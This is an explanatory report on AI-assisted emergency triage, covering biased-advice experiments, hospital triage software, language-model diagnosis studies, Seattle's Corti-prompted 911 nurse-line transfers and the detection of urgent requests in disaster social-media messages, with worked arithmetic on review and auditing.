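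Biased flags did not produce a significant disparity. The difference between flags and instructions is fairly clear for Muslim men. It is less certain for African-American men because the confidence intervals for clinicians overlap a great deal (1.06 to 2.25 with instructions and 0.76 to 1.65 with flags). Participants followed flags much less than instructions, which may be the whole reason flags did less harm.

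If so, flags would also help less when the system is right. Participants without clinical training hardly responded to flags, even from the unbiased model. Clinicians responded to the unbiased model's flags but not to the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have found the biased model unreasonable because it flagged so many calls. An emergency service would have to check that its staff still act on correct flags before concluding that this form of advice is safer.

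Participants in the experiment read written summaries, so they didn't hear frightened callers or have to ask follow-up questions. The summaries also stated the man's race outright, which may have put participants on their guard. A name or an accent might have revealed an existing bias. The researchers deliberately biased the model, GPT-2, by training it on 2,000 short sentences. GPT-2 was already old at the time, but its age matters little because the study tested how people respond to biased advice, not how biased current models are.

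### Triage tools in working hospitals

Hospitals have used triage software on far more patients than these experiments included, but usually without a randomised comparison. In their review *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, Hong, Crowder and colleagues describe the effect of such tools on patients as still poorly defined.

One of the larger evaluations concerns TriageGO, which three emergency departments in one US health system introduced between 2021 and 2023. According to *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), the tool uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and means of arrival to estimate their risk of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission to hospital. If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough, it recommends one of the two most urgent levels. Otherwise,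 it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission. The nurse sees the recommended level with a short explanation and may choose another.

In the 180 days after each department began using the AI tool, nurses put 35.4% of patients in the two least urgent levels, up from 23.9% in the 180 days before. The share in the middle level fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. Patients in the two least urgent levels can often go to a fast-track area. The median visit became 19 minutes shorter, or about 16 minutes after adjusting for other changes. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits.

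Moving patients to a less urgent level is good for them only if their original level was too urgent. Such overtriage seems to be common. According to *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*, a study of more than five million emergency visits at 21 US hospitals found overtriage in 28.9% of visits and undertriage in 3.3%. At the TriageGO hospitals, the number of patients in the two most urgent levels was about 22,700 both before and after the change, so nurses don't seem to have stopped using those levels. JikGuard's *What if AI ran ER triage?*, a reposted press article on an earlier study of the tool, reports that nurses also got better at identifying patients who needed admission, surgery or intensive care.

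This evidence is still weaker than a trial's because other changes at the hospitals between the two periods could have contributed to the results, although the departments started at different times, which makes a single outside cause less likely. Several of the authors work for the corporate group behind the tool. Their 2026 paper, which is mainly about money, reports $15.4 million in additional revenue. A hospital might therefore keep such a tool for shorter visits and higher income even if nobody had checked whether the nurses catch its mistakes.

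*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* randomly assigned 18,000 patients to software from the company Infermedica or one of two standard triage scales. The odds of death were 61% lower with the software than with one of those scales, the Manchester Triage System. Few medical treatments achieve as much, even though a triage level changes only how soon and where a patient gets treatment. Other hospitals should check whether they can repeat the result before relying on it.

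Reviewers do not always follow such tools. On a US nurse advice line, software suggested how soon callers should get care, and nurses then discussed the calls with an emergency physician. *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety* covers 15,196 of these consultations. The physicians agreed with the software in 56.0%, chose a less urgent option in 34.0% and a more urgent one in 10.0%. The software had told nearly three-quarters of the callers to seek immediate care, so there was plenty of room to lower the urgency. These physicians had expertise and authority, discussed each case with a nurse, and clearly used their own judgement. Like any override rate, these figures don't show how often the physicians were right.

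### A language model that beat doctors at triage

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in April 2026, reported that OpenAI's o1 made better diagnoses than two experienced doctors in a Boston emergency department. The model and the doctors used the written records of 76 real patients to list possible diagnoses at three stages, beginning with the little that was known at triage. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing which were the model's. The study did not test who was better at deciding which patients need help first, though news of it could easily give that impression.

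At triage, o1 named the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 51 patients (67.1%), while the two doctors did so for 42 (55.3%) and 38 (50.0%). By ward admission, when more information was available, the gap between o1 and the better doctor had shrunk to less than three percentage points.

The model and the doctors were not asked who should go first or how long a patient could safely wait. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency decisions often concern triage and immediate treatment more than the exact diagnosis. The ability to judge urgency can differ from the ability to diagnose. For example, a nurse may know that a grey, sweating patient can't wait without knowing whether he has a heart attack or a torn artery. In a separate test on teaching cases, a related model did not list significantly more of the dangerous, must-not-miss diagnoses than physicians did.

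In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing, an outside researcher at the University of Sheffield, noted that the study had not analysed which patients the model got wrong. If its errors were concentrated among older people or those who don't speak English, the model would serve those patients poorly despite high average performance.

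An earlier study at the University of California, San Francisco did test ranking. According to Healthcare Dive, researchers showed a language model 10,000 pairs of emergency patients with different urgency levels and asked which patient was more seriously ill. It chose correctly in 8,940 pairs (89%), and did better when the two levels were further apart. Berthold (2024), in *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?*, explains that the correct answers came from scores nurses gave the patients on arrival. The 89% therefore measures agreement with nurses, and the model would have been marked wrong if it had corrected a nurse's mistake.

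Results like these go out of date quickly. *Triaging patients* (Healthcare in Europe, October 2025) reported research from Vilnius in which nurses and doctors sorted written cases more accurately than ChatGPT, which put 29% of cases in the most urgent category. But the researchers had used version 3.5, which was already several generations old. Newer models can also have problems. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) found that when information arrives in stages, as in real triage, language models tend to stay with the patient's first complaint and give too little weight to what comes later. The trauma doctors did something similar when they answered before hearing the examination findings.

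### When does a person improve on the software?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

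In the review, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54). One team in the review gave people an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

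Some simple arithmetic points the same way. Suppose a reviewer and the software each answer a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent. If *h* is her accuracy and *a* is the software's, then when they disagree,

chance that she is right = *h*(1 − *a*) / [*h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*)].

With the earlier figures of 84% for the dispatcher and 94% for the software, a dispatcher who overruled the software at every disagreement would be right 25% of the time. If the figures were swapped, she would be right 75% of the time.

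A reviewer is more likely to be right to overrule the software if she has evidence it lacks, but overruling it can make sense even when she is probably wrong. An upgrade with a one-in-four chance of being right is worthwhile if missing an emergency does more than three times as much harm as a needless upgrade. The experiments in the review mostly scored accuracy or quality, so a reviewer who sensibly accepted some needless upgrades to avoid missing emergencies could appear to be making decisions worse.

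A follow-up suggests that better AI has not changed the general pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, which yielded 420 suitable papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. Results in both reviews varied greatly between experiments, so neither average can predict what will happen in a particular control room.

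People and AI together tended to do better when they handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, but it is relevant to emergency work, where a reviewer often repeats the judgement the software has just made. A nurse might add more by looking for signs the software can't detect than by working out a second triage level from the same vital signs.

### Should the system decide alone?

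If software ranks patients better than staff do, and staff make its rankings worse when they review them, a service that insists on human review is accepting avoidable harm. The review also takes time that nurses and dispatchers could spend on patients. And if Green is right that a nominal reviewer mainly serves to take the blame, the reviewer doesn't benefit from the arrangement either.

There is some evidence for each step. GPT-4 alone scored far higher on difficult written cases than physicians who could consult it. In Copenhagen, accepting every alert automatically would have found more cardiac arrests, and found them sooner. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked triage nurses at six New York hospitals to predict which patients the hospital would admit. According to epocrates, a medical reference service,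 the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the software 85.4%, and adding the nurses' predictions to the software's did not improve on the software alone.

One reply is that the software in these comparisons was not really working alone. In the Boston study, o1 read records that hospital staff had written after meeting the patient. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only text, while clinicians also use what they see and hear, such as how distressed someone sounds. If a hospital removed the nurse from triage, someone would still have to notice and record that the woman with jaw pain was grey and sweating. This is a good argument for keeping a nurse at the entrance, but a weaker one for letting her overrule the software, since she could enter what she sees and let the software decide.

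The tasks were also narrower than ranking patients by urgency. Hospital admission is an imperfect guide to urgency, because a patient with a severe allergic reaction may need treatment within minutes and go home the same day, while a frail patient may wait safely for hours and then stay a week. Software that predicts admission better than nurses do could still rank the frail patient first.

A more practical objection is that the software can fail. During the Copenhagen trial, the program processed only about three-quarters of calls because its servers were too small and kept failing. Dispatchers handled the rest as usual. A service whose staff had lost the habit of recognising cardiac arrests would have had no good way to handle those calls.

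In Adam's experiment, clinicians who were fair by themselves passed on the model's bias when its advice was worded as an instruction. This undermines another argument for human review, that people protect callers from biased software. To detect the bias, the service would have needed someone to compare outcomes across many callers, which it can do whether or not a person approves each decision.

A service can use different arrangements for different decisions. It could let the software send a cardiac arrest team without a dispatcher's approval, while dispatchers could still send one to any caller the software had missed. Nobody could then veto a correct alert, and the main drawback would be unnecessary journeys, which the service can count. Letting software lower a patient's priority without review is more dangerous, because the patient may wait for hours before anyone can notice the mistake.

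To find out whether staff add anything to the software's decisions, researchers need to compare staff deciding alone, staff deciding with the software, and the software deciding alone. Most trials in emergency work include only the first two groups. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of risk scores for dispatchers who had more patients needing an ambulance than ambulances to send. Such a trial can show whether the scores help dispatchers. A third group, in which the ambulance automatically went to the patient with the highest score, could also show whether dispatchers improve on the scores.

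## Can reviewers catch the urgent cases that the system ranks low?

Reviewers who check only flagged cases cannot find an urgent case that the software failed to flag. They might find it by reading the unflagged cases too, but there are usually far more of those, and people often overlook things that seldom appear. A dispatcher who speaks to every caller is in a better position to catch these cases. In Seattle, AI suggests which 911 callers can do without an immediate ambulance, and dispatchers make the final decision. The city has published no figures on how often they catch a wrong suggestion.

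### What a check of flagged cases can recover

Suppose 10,000 messages arrive after a flood and 200 of them are urgent. The software has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to read each message.

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total | Time to read them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 170 | 490 | 660 | 5.5 hours |
| Not flagged | 30 | 9,310 | 9,340 | 78 hours |
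| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 | 83 hours |

A reviewer finds an urgent message about every two minutes among the flagged messages, but only every 2.6 hours on average among the unflagged ones. A service with few staff will sensibly start with the flagged messages and may never get to the others. In that case, it will miss 30 people who need help, even if its reviewers make no mistakes.

About three-quarters of the flagged messages are false alarms, so reviewers get used to rejecting flags and will probably reject some correct ones. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of the correct flags, she passes on 153 of the 200 urgent messages (76.5%). Without her, the software would have passed on 170 (85%).

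Her review can still be very useful. Suppose she also rejects 90% of the false alarms, which cuts the list from 660 addresses to 202. If the service has enough boats for about 200 trips and no way to choose among the flagged addresses, it would reach about 150 of the urgent ones with her review and only about 52 without it. By greatly reducing overtriage, she frees boats for people who need them. But the service would be wrong to describe her as a safeguard against missed emergencies.

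In general, let *s* be the software's sensitivity and *k* the share of true flags that reviewers keep. Let *u* be the share of unflagged cases that they open, and *v* the share of urgent cases they recognise among those. Then

share of urgent cases that survive = *s* × *k* + (1 − *s*) × *u* × *v*.

If reviewers open no unflagged cases, *u* is zero and the result is *s* × *k*, which cannot exceed the software's sensitivity. Here it is 0.85 × 0.9 = 76.5%.

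The formula assumes that reviewers get through all the flagged cases in time and pick unflagged ones at random. It also assumes that the software performs as well in a real emergency as it did in testing, which is doubtful in a disaster unlike the ones in its training data. If the software gives each message a score, reviewers can do better than a random pick by starting just below the threshold, where they will find the urgent cases that it narrowly missed. That won't help someone whose message scored close to zero because the software misinterpreted it.

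### Auditing the cases nobody opened

A service can estimate how many urgent cases its software misses by having someone read a random sample of the unflagged ones. If *q* is the share of unflagged cases that are urgent and *n* is the size of the sample, then

chance of finding none = (1 − *q*)^*n*.

In the flood example, *q* is 30 out of 9,340, or about 0.3%. An auditor who spends two and a half hours reading 300 unflagged messages will find no urgent ones about 38% of the time. Her manager might then accurately report that the audit found no missed emergencies.

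An audit can find no urgent messages in its sample even when the software has missed many. As a rule of thumb, if an auditor finds none in *n* messages, the true share could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For 300 messages that is 1%, or 93 missed messages among the 9,340. If the software caught 170 urgent messages and missed 93, its sensitivity would be about 65%, so the audit cannot distinguish a perfect system from one that misses a third of emergencies. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 30 missed messages, the auditor would need to read about 900, which takes longer than reviewing everything the software flagged.

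These figures assume a random sample. The first 300 messages of the morning are not random, since people trapped overnight may write at different hours and in different words. The figures also assume that the auditor recognises every urgent message she reads. If she misses three in ten, the chance of a clean result rises from 38% to about 51%.

Sampling works even less well for calls that are very rarely urgent. Heartland Fire & Rescue's *Nurse Navigator* (2024), a presentation by a fire service in San Diego County, cites Vithalani, Scott and Olola's (2021) study of 911 calls in the Dallas area. In the categories of call that Heartland planned to send to a nurse, seven of 11,251 patients (0.062%) had a critical illness for which time mattered. This is a strong argument for sending such calls to a nurse. But at that rate, a random check of 300 calls would find none of these patients 83% of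 the time, and an auditor would need to check about 4,800 calls to be reasonably sure of finding one.

The Dallas researchers avoided this problem by comparing the calls with the records that ambulance crews made of the patients. A service can also avoid it by listing everyone who went into intensive care, died or rang again within a day, and looking up how the software had ranked each of them. A bad outcome doesn't prove the ranking was wrong, since some patients die however quickly help comes, but the list is short enough for an expert to read.

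This method depends on ambulance crews recording what was wrong with each caller. If software and a dispatcher decide that a caller doesn't need an ambulance, no crew examines him or makes that record, and the service may have nothing to compare with its decision.

### Rare cases are easy to miss

Reviewers would still miss some urgent cases even if they read everything. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

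Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) describe adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%.

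People who seldom find anything seem to want stronger evidence before they say yes, and they stop searching each picture sooner. This is often reasonable, because it prevents false alarms when almost everything is harmless. Some misses may also come from pressing the wrong key. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that most of the increase in misses for rare targets disappeared when volunteers could take back their previous answer. An undo button might therefore help with obvious cases, but such slips are unlikely to explain the missed cancers, since radiologists don't work by pressing a key as fast as they can.

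Reading emergency messages is a different task from searching a picture. The closest evidence comes from computer security. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking the Human*, gave people 300 emails to handle, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were most likely to succeed when they were rarest. Unlike attacks, urgent pleas aren't disguised, but a tired volunteer could still skim past one after hundreds of messages about blocked roads.

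In the flood example, about 26% of flagged messages are urgent, compared with 2% of all messages and 0.3% of unflagged ones. Software that filters well therefore makes the flagged pile easier to review and the unflagged pile harder. If people read all 10,000 messages without software and missed 30% of the urgent ones, they would catch 140 in 83 hours. With the software, a reviewer who wrongly dismissed one in ten of the urgent messages it flagged would catch 153 in 5.5 hours. If people then read every unflagged message and again missed 30% of the urgent ones, they would find another 21 in 78 more hours. Whether that is worth doing depends on how many volunteers the service has and how long a stranded family can wait.

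### A correct level in the wrong order

A reviewer who sees one case at a time can judge whether its priority level is reasonable, but not whether it should come before the others. Suppose one ambulance is free and two people are waiting at level 3. A man has fallen and may have broken his hip. A woman has had stomach pain since the morning and now feels faint when she stands, which could mean internal bleeding. The software has put the man ahead. Two reviewers check the cases, but each sees only one record, so both accept level 3 and neither notices that the woman should go first.

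With 12 people waiting, there are 66 pairs to compare. A reviewer who opens the 12 records one after another can make those comparisons only if they remember the earlier patients well.

A reviewer also can't see who will wait longer because of an upgrade. If she moves one patient up, the patient who would have gone first has to wait until the ambulance comes back, and so does everyone behind them. Upgrading doubtful cases is sensible when ambulances are idle, but if reviewers do it all evening, too many patients end up at the top level for the ranking to help. A dispatcher who can see a district's whole queue can weigh one patient against another, but only while both are still in it.

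### Seattle's nurse line

Since 2022, Seattle's fire department has moved some 911 callers with apparently minor problems out of its queue and sent them to nurses in Texas. The parent company of American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs the nurse line. According to Beekman, in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*, the nurses can advise callers, arrange a video appointment, book an Uber to a clinic or order an ambulance.

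AMR normally pays penalties if its ambulances arrive late. In 2022 the fire department changed the contract so that ambulances ordered by the nurses have no time limit, and the city stopped tracking how long they take. Even when a nurse recognises that a caller needs an ambulance, the contract does not require it to come quickly. Lisa Herbold, who chaired the council's public safety committee at the time, told the *Seattle Times* that she had not known about the reduced oversight and would have objected. She also had not known that most callers sent to the line would still go to hospital by ambulance (Beekman, *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight*).

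The risk became public through the case of Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old who called 911 in 2022. A dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line, and she waited more than ten hours for an ambulance despite calling 911 several more times. She was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate sued the city and AMR, which denied the allegations, partly because it is unclear when she died and whether the wait killed her. AMR settled in the summer of 2026.

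AI did not prompt that transfer. The department started using live prompts in December 2023, more than a year after Hogan's call. Some accounts have mixed the two up. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-written summary, attributes delayed responses and at least one wrongful death lawsuit partly to the software. Hogan's case does show how badly a transfer can go wrong, and the same relaxed standards still applied when the software began recommending transfers.

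### What the prompts changed

The software comes from Corti, a Danish company that had worked with the department since before the pandemic. At first, Corti's AI checked only completed calls, to see whether dispatchers had asked the right questions. It now monitors every medical call live. Beekman (2026) reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that when the software identifies a call as suitable for the nurse line, it displays a message on the dispatcher's screen.

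A flag here means a call seems less urgent, so a wrong flag can cause undertriage if the dispatcher follows it. She is much better placed to catch a wrong flag than the flood coordinator with her unread messages, because she is already talking to the caller. She can hear that he is out of breath and ask when it started. The department says she makes the final decision and nobody penalises her for ignoring a prompt. In principle, she has the evidence, competence and authority that a meaningful review needs.

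Dispatchers transferred more callers once the prompts began. In a 2024 announcement from Corti, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the technology with increasing referrals to nurses by more than 50%. The department corrected this to 32% in May 2026, after questions from the *Seattle Times*. Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance* gives a total of about 7,400 transfers in 2024. If that is 32% more than the year before, the increase is about 1,800 callers. The software may not account for all of it, because the department was also getting more calls.

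We can't tell from the 32% rise whether the extra transfers were appropriate. Dispatchers may previously have sent ambulances to people with sore throats because they forgot about the nurse line, in which case the prompts corrected overtriage. They may also have started to transfer callers they would otherwise have rightly kept in the emergency system. Corti says the increase was in line with the department's protocols, but a transfer can follow protocol and still be wrong for a particular patient.

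The prompts were meant to make dispatchers more consistent, because some used the nurse line much more than others, but Sayre said in 2025 that this had not happened. If every dispatcher had obeyed the software, their transfer rates should have moved closer together, so at least some were using their own judgement. But the rates would also have stayed apart if half the dispatchers followed nearly every prompt and the other half ignored nearly all of them. Without knowing what was wrong with the callers, nobody can say which dispatchers were right. Sayre nevertheless said that the department had validated the system and that the next step was to use it for more serious calls.

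### Calls that leave the system

At a council committee meeting on 8 September 2026, fire chief Harold Scoggins said that because transferred calls are low-level emergencies, they are "now out of our system". Steen (2026) reported in *Gun violence “crisis” prompts Public Safety Committee to recommend $418,000 consultant* that, according to an estimate from the same meeting, the city had no tracking data for 9,000 diverted calls.

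A dispatcher who transfers a caller therefore may never learn whether he recovered or ended up in intensive care. Without that information, she can't tell which prompts to distrust, and her managers can't tell whether she is catching the bad ones. If Seattle's transferred callers had the same rate of critical illness as the Dallas patients, four or five of the 7,400 would have been critically ill. The true number could easily be higher or lower, because Seattle may choose which callers to transfer differently. The city would need to trace the transferred callers to find those who were critically ill, and it has not been collecting the waiting times from AMR.

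The missing data also makes the system's benefits harder to judge. Officials told the committee that ambulance response times seemed to have improved. Some of the improvement may be real, because an ambulance that doesn't go to a minor case is free for someone else. But the average can also improve because the slowest responses no longer count towards it. Suppose nine patients wait ten minutes each and one waits 70, for an average of 16 minutes. If the patient who waits 70 minutes is moved to the nurse line and still waits that long, the official average falls to ten minutes, although nobody gets help sooner.

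The department's main defence is that it has too few vehicles. Scoggins said call numbers were rising rapidly and the nurse line was a tool to help with this increase, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). Corti says trained dispatchers make every decision and its software only supports them. Daniel Beekman's June report also quotes Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, who said it was unclear whether the system was good or bad and the public needed to know much more.

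There is good evidence for nurse lines in general. Wilson, Johnson and Hatzimasoura (2024), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial Evaluating the Effects of Nurse-led Triage of 911 Calls*, studied a year of calls in Washington, DC, where ambulance dispatches fell by nearly 40% and transports by 30%. Seattle's fire department says that 40% of transferred callers end up with something other than an emergency response, according to MRSC, which advises local governments in Washington State. These figures support having nurses take such calls, but they don't show that software improves the choice of callers or that it is safe to stop measuring how long the others wait.

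Some other cities have kept time limits for ambulances that nurses order, and some automatically raise a patient's priority if the ambulance is late. An automatic upgrade could help someone like Hogan even if the dispatcher and the nurse had both misjudged her, because it depends only on how long she has waited.

### A warning from 2019

Before any of this began, a technology officer in Seattle's city government warned the fire department in a 2019 memo that experimenting with AI on 911 medical calls carried equity risks. According to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), she was concerned about bias linked to callers' accents, disabilities and race. She recommended ways to reduce the risk, including a plan to share details with the public. Those recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere", according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911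 calls* (2026), which carried the *Seattle Times* story on 5 November 2026.

The memo does not show that the software is biased. Dispatchers would struggle to notice any bias from individual calls, as clinicians did in Adam's crisis-line experiment, so the city would have to compare outcomes across many callers. But the department had no figures on outcomes to share in May 2026, and the city had not assessed the system under its surveillance ordinance, which requires a review of some technologies that monitor people. After the memo became public, experts called on the department to suspend the system and complete a public evaluation before using it again.

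The city has handled a newer Corti product more openly. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a pilot in which software transcribes what ambulance crews and patients say. Crews must tell patients about the transcription, patients can refuse it, and the crew checks the text before copying any of it into the medical record. A transcription mistake can hurt someone, but the crew is with the patient when it happens. The dispatch prompts influence whether a crew goes at all, and the department used them for more than two years without telling callers or holding a public review.

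At the September meeting, council members asked that the next ambulance contract include data on transferred calls, and officials agreed this was possible. The committee's chair, Bob Kettle, wants the city to track the waits and consider time limits. But AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025, so any change before that contract ends needs the company's consent.

Officials also told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the AI program, but gave no details. Sayre is a professor there, so the results will be more convincing if the evaluators are not involved in his work. They could test how the prompts affect who gets transferred by hiding them on a random half of calls, as the Copenhagen researchers did with cardiac arrest alerts. To learn whether dispatchers stop the dangerous transfers, they would also need records from AMR, the nurse line and the hospitals showing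 what happened to the callers afterwards.

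## Can language models read urgency from what the public writes?

Language models can find many urgent messages, but they do much better with some kinds than with others. In a 2026 test, the small model that was best at recognising reports of injured and dead people did poorly at recognising requests for urgent help. Urgent messages are hard to recognise partly because people in danger may write calmly, briefly or without saying where they are.

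Public messages matter most when phone lines fail. When Hurricane Harvey overloaded Houston's 911 system in 2017, people asked for help on social media, and accounts such as @HarveyRescue collected their addresses, according to *Social media and climate-related disaster management in Africa*. Sorting such messages by hand is slow. During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the American Red Cross gathered more than two million posts and searched them for keywords such as "shelter". *Examining hurricane–related social media topics longitudinally and at scale* reports that 31 volunteers replied to 2,386 of them, fewer than one in 800.

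### From a stream of messages to a ranked list

Most systems rank messages by filtering, grouping, labelling, mapping and scoring them, and some also summarise them. *Helping Crisis Responders Find the Informative Needle in the Tweet Haystack* (Derczynski, Bontcheva and colleagues, 2018) describes Emina, a tool that tags useful messages with any of eight kinds of actionable detail, such as people in need or threats to rescue work.

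A person in need can be missed at any of these steps. A filter that looks for "flood" or "rescue" would discard the earlier message "water on the stairs now, my grandmother can't walk", because it contains neither word. A language model could infer a flood from the message, though it might also infer a burst pipe.

Removing duplicates saves a reviewer from reading the same news story 500 times. One method gives similar texts similar codes, so the software can find near-copies quickly. But if someone copies a neighbour's message about a grandmother and changes only the flat number, the software may treat two households as one.

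The next step labels the type of need. "Water on the stairs" could end up under damage to buildings, a crowded category. *Disaster Impacts Surveillance from Social Media with Topic Modeling and Feature Extraction* cites a finding that messages about infrastructure can make up half of all useful posts. The software then finds no place named in the text, so it may leave the message off the map or put it in the home town on the sender's profile. The scoring step may rank the message low because it doesn't ask for anything. Finally, a summary may reduce it to "residents report water entering homes".

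If each of these six steps independently keeps 95% of the urgent messages, only about 74% reach the coordinator.

### Sentiment, urgency and actual need

Sentiment analysis labels a text as positive, negative or neutral, or by emotion. It is cheap and widely available, so a service might use it and mistake negative messages for urgent ones. Urgency classification tries to label how soon the author needs help. Actual need depends on the author's situation, which the text may not reveal. The four messages below are invented.

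| Message | Sentiment | Emotion | Urgency | Actual need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Four of us are upstairs at 18 Mill Lane. The stairs have collapsed and the water is still rising." | Neutral | Calm | High | Rescue by boat |
| "Three days without power and nobody picks up the phone. You people are a disgrace!!!" | Negative | Anger | Low | Electricity, but nobody is in danger |
| "HELP, trapped by the flood with my mother-in-law and the wine has run out" | Negative | Amusement | None | None |
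| "Thank you Lord for keeping us safe so far. Please let the roof hold until morning." | Positive | Gratitude, fear | Possibly high | Shelter before the roof fails |

Sorting the messages from most to least negative would put the complaint and the joke first and the two households that need help last.

Emotion labels would capture the fear in the prayer but miss the calm report from Mill Lane. An urgency classifier should catch that report, because collapsed stairs and rising water are dangerous however calmly someone describes them. No classifier can detect a need that the author leaves out. If the angry customer's father relied on an electric oxygen machine, the same complaint would come from a household in serious danger, but someone would have to ask to find out.

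Data from real disasters also suggest that emotional messages are seldom the urgent ones. In TREC Incident Streams, a research competition that ran from 2018 to 2021, human assessors labelled tweets by type and priority. Buntain, McCreadie and Soboroff (2022) report in *Incident Streams 2021 off the Deep End* that tweets expressing sentiment had the second-lowest average priority of 25 types, above only irrelevant tweets. Calls for evacuation and requests for search and rescue had the highest.

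Distress and urgency differ even among people who are thinking about suicide. *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,309 chats with suicidal people on an Israeli hotline. In 312 of them, volunteers and their supervisors had feared an attempt within hours or days and called in the police or a child protection service. Language about a specific plan and intent was the strongest sign of such a chat (odds ratio 1.77). Expressions of emotional pain (0.87) and depressive symptoms (0.81) were associated with slightly lower odds. The study compared suicidal people only with one another, so these results don't mean that despair is a sign of safety.

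Low, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *Text Psychometrics*, found something similar in conversations from Crisis Text Line, a US charity that counsels people by text message. They trained a model to predict which conversations would end with a call to the emergency services. Mentions of lethal means contributed about 28 times as much to its predictions as expressions of hopelessness. Depressed mood and anxiety contributed more than hopelessness, so emotional language can still be one useful clue among several.

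### What a whole region's messages can show

Large numbers of messages can reveal where a disaster has done the most damage, even if few of the people posting need help. *Rapid assessment of disaster damage using social media activity* (Kryvasheyeu and colleagues, 2016) examined Twitter use in 50 US metropolitan areas before, during and after Hurricane Sandy. It found that the number of tweets per person correlated strongly with the economic damage per person, and found support for the pattern in a wide range of other disasters. *Quantifying the Digital Traces of Hurricane Sandy on Flickr* (Preis, Moat and colleagues, 2013) found that the number of photographs labelled with the hurricane's name closely tracked air pressure in New Jersey.

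A planner without damage reports could use such counts to decide which towns to inspect first. Average mood might also help if messages from one town suddenly became more fearful than those from its neighbours. Jokes and prayers don't distort these measures much, because both show that people are thinking about the storm.

A regional measure of mood gives every message from the region the same score, so a coordinator can't use it to choose which one to open. Within a region, negative messages can even be less likely than others to contain rescue requests. Suppose 60% of messages from a badly flooded district are negative, compared with 30% elsewhere. Inside the district, 2% of the negative messages and 4% of the others contain rescue requests, because trapped people stick to the facts while their neighbours complain. The share of negative messages would correctly identify the district, but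 sorting its messages by negativity would push the rescue requests down the list.

### How well models find urgent requests

Computer scientists usually call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". They often combine the two in an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × positive predictive value × sensitivity / (positive predictive value + sensitivity).

An F1 score is high only when precision and sensitivity are both high. A model that flags every message has perfect sensitivity but a low F1 score, because most of its flags are wrong.

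Older systems performed poorly on much of this task in early benchmarks. TREC Incident Streams produced 136,263 labelled tweets from 98 events. In its first year, systems were fairly good at identifying news and sentiment but performed poorly on search and rescue requests, which were among the rarest types. In 2021, the best systems from five teams still had average F1 scores below 0.4.

A tweet's priority in this competition reflected how quickly emergency officers should see it, not whether its author needed help. *Event-Related Bias Removal for Real-time Disaster Events* (2020) gives the example of a tweet from the 2013 Colorado floods, labelled critical, that told people to move away from a creek because a "wall of water" was coming. Officials would want to see that warning, but it doesn't identify anyone for a coordinator to rescue.

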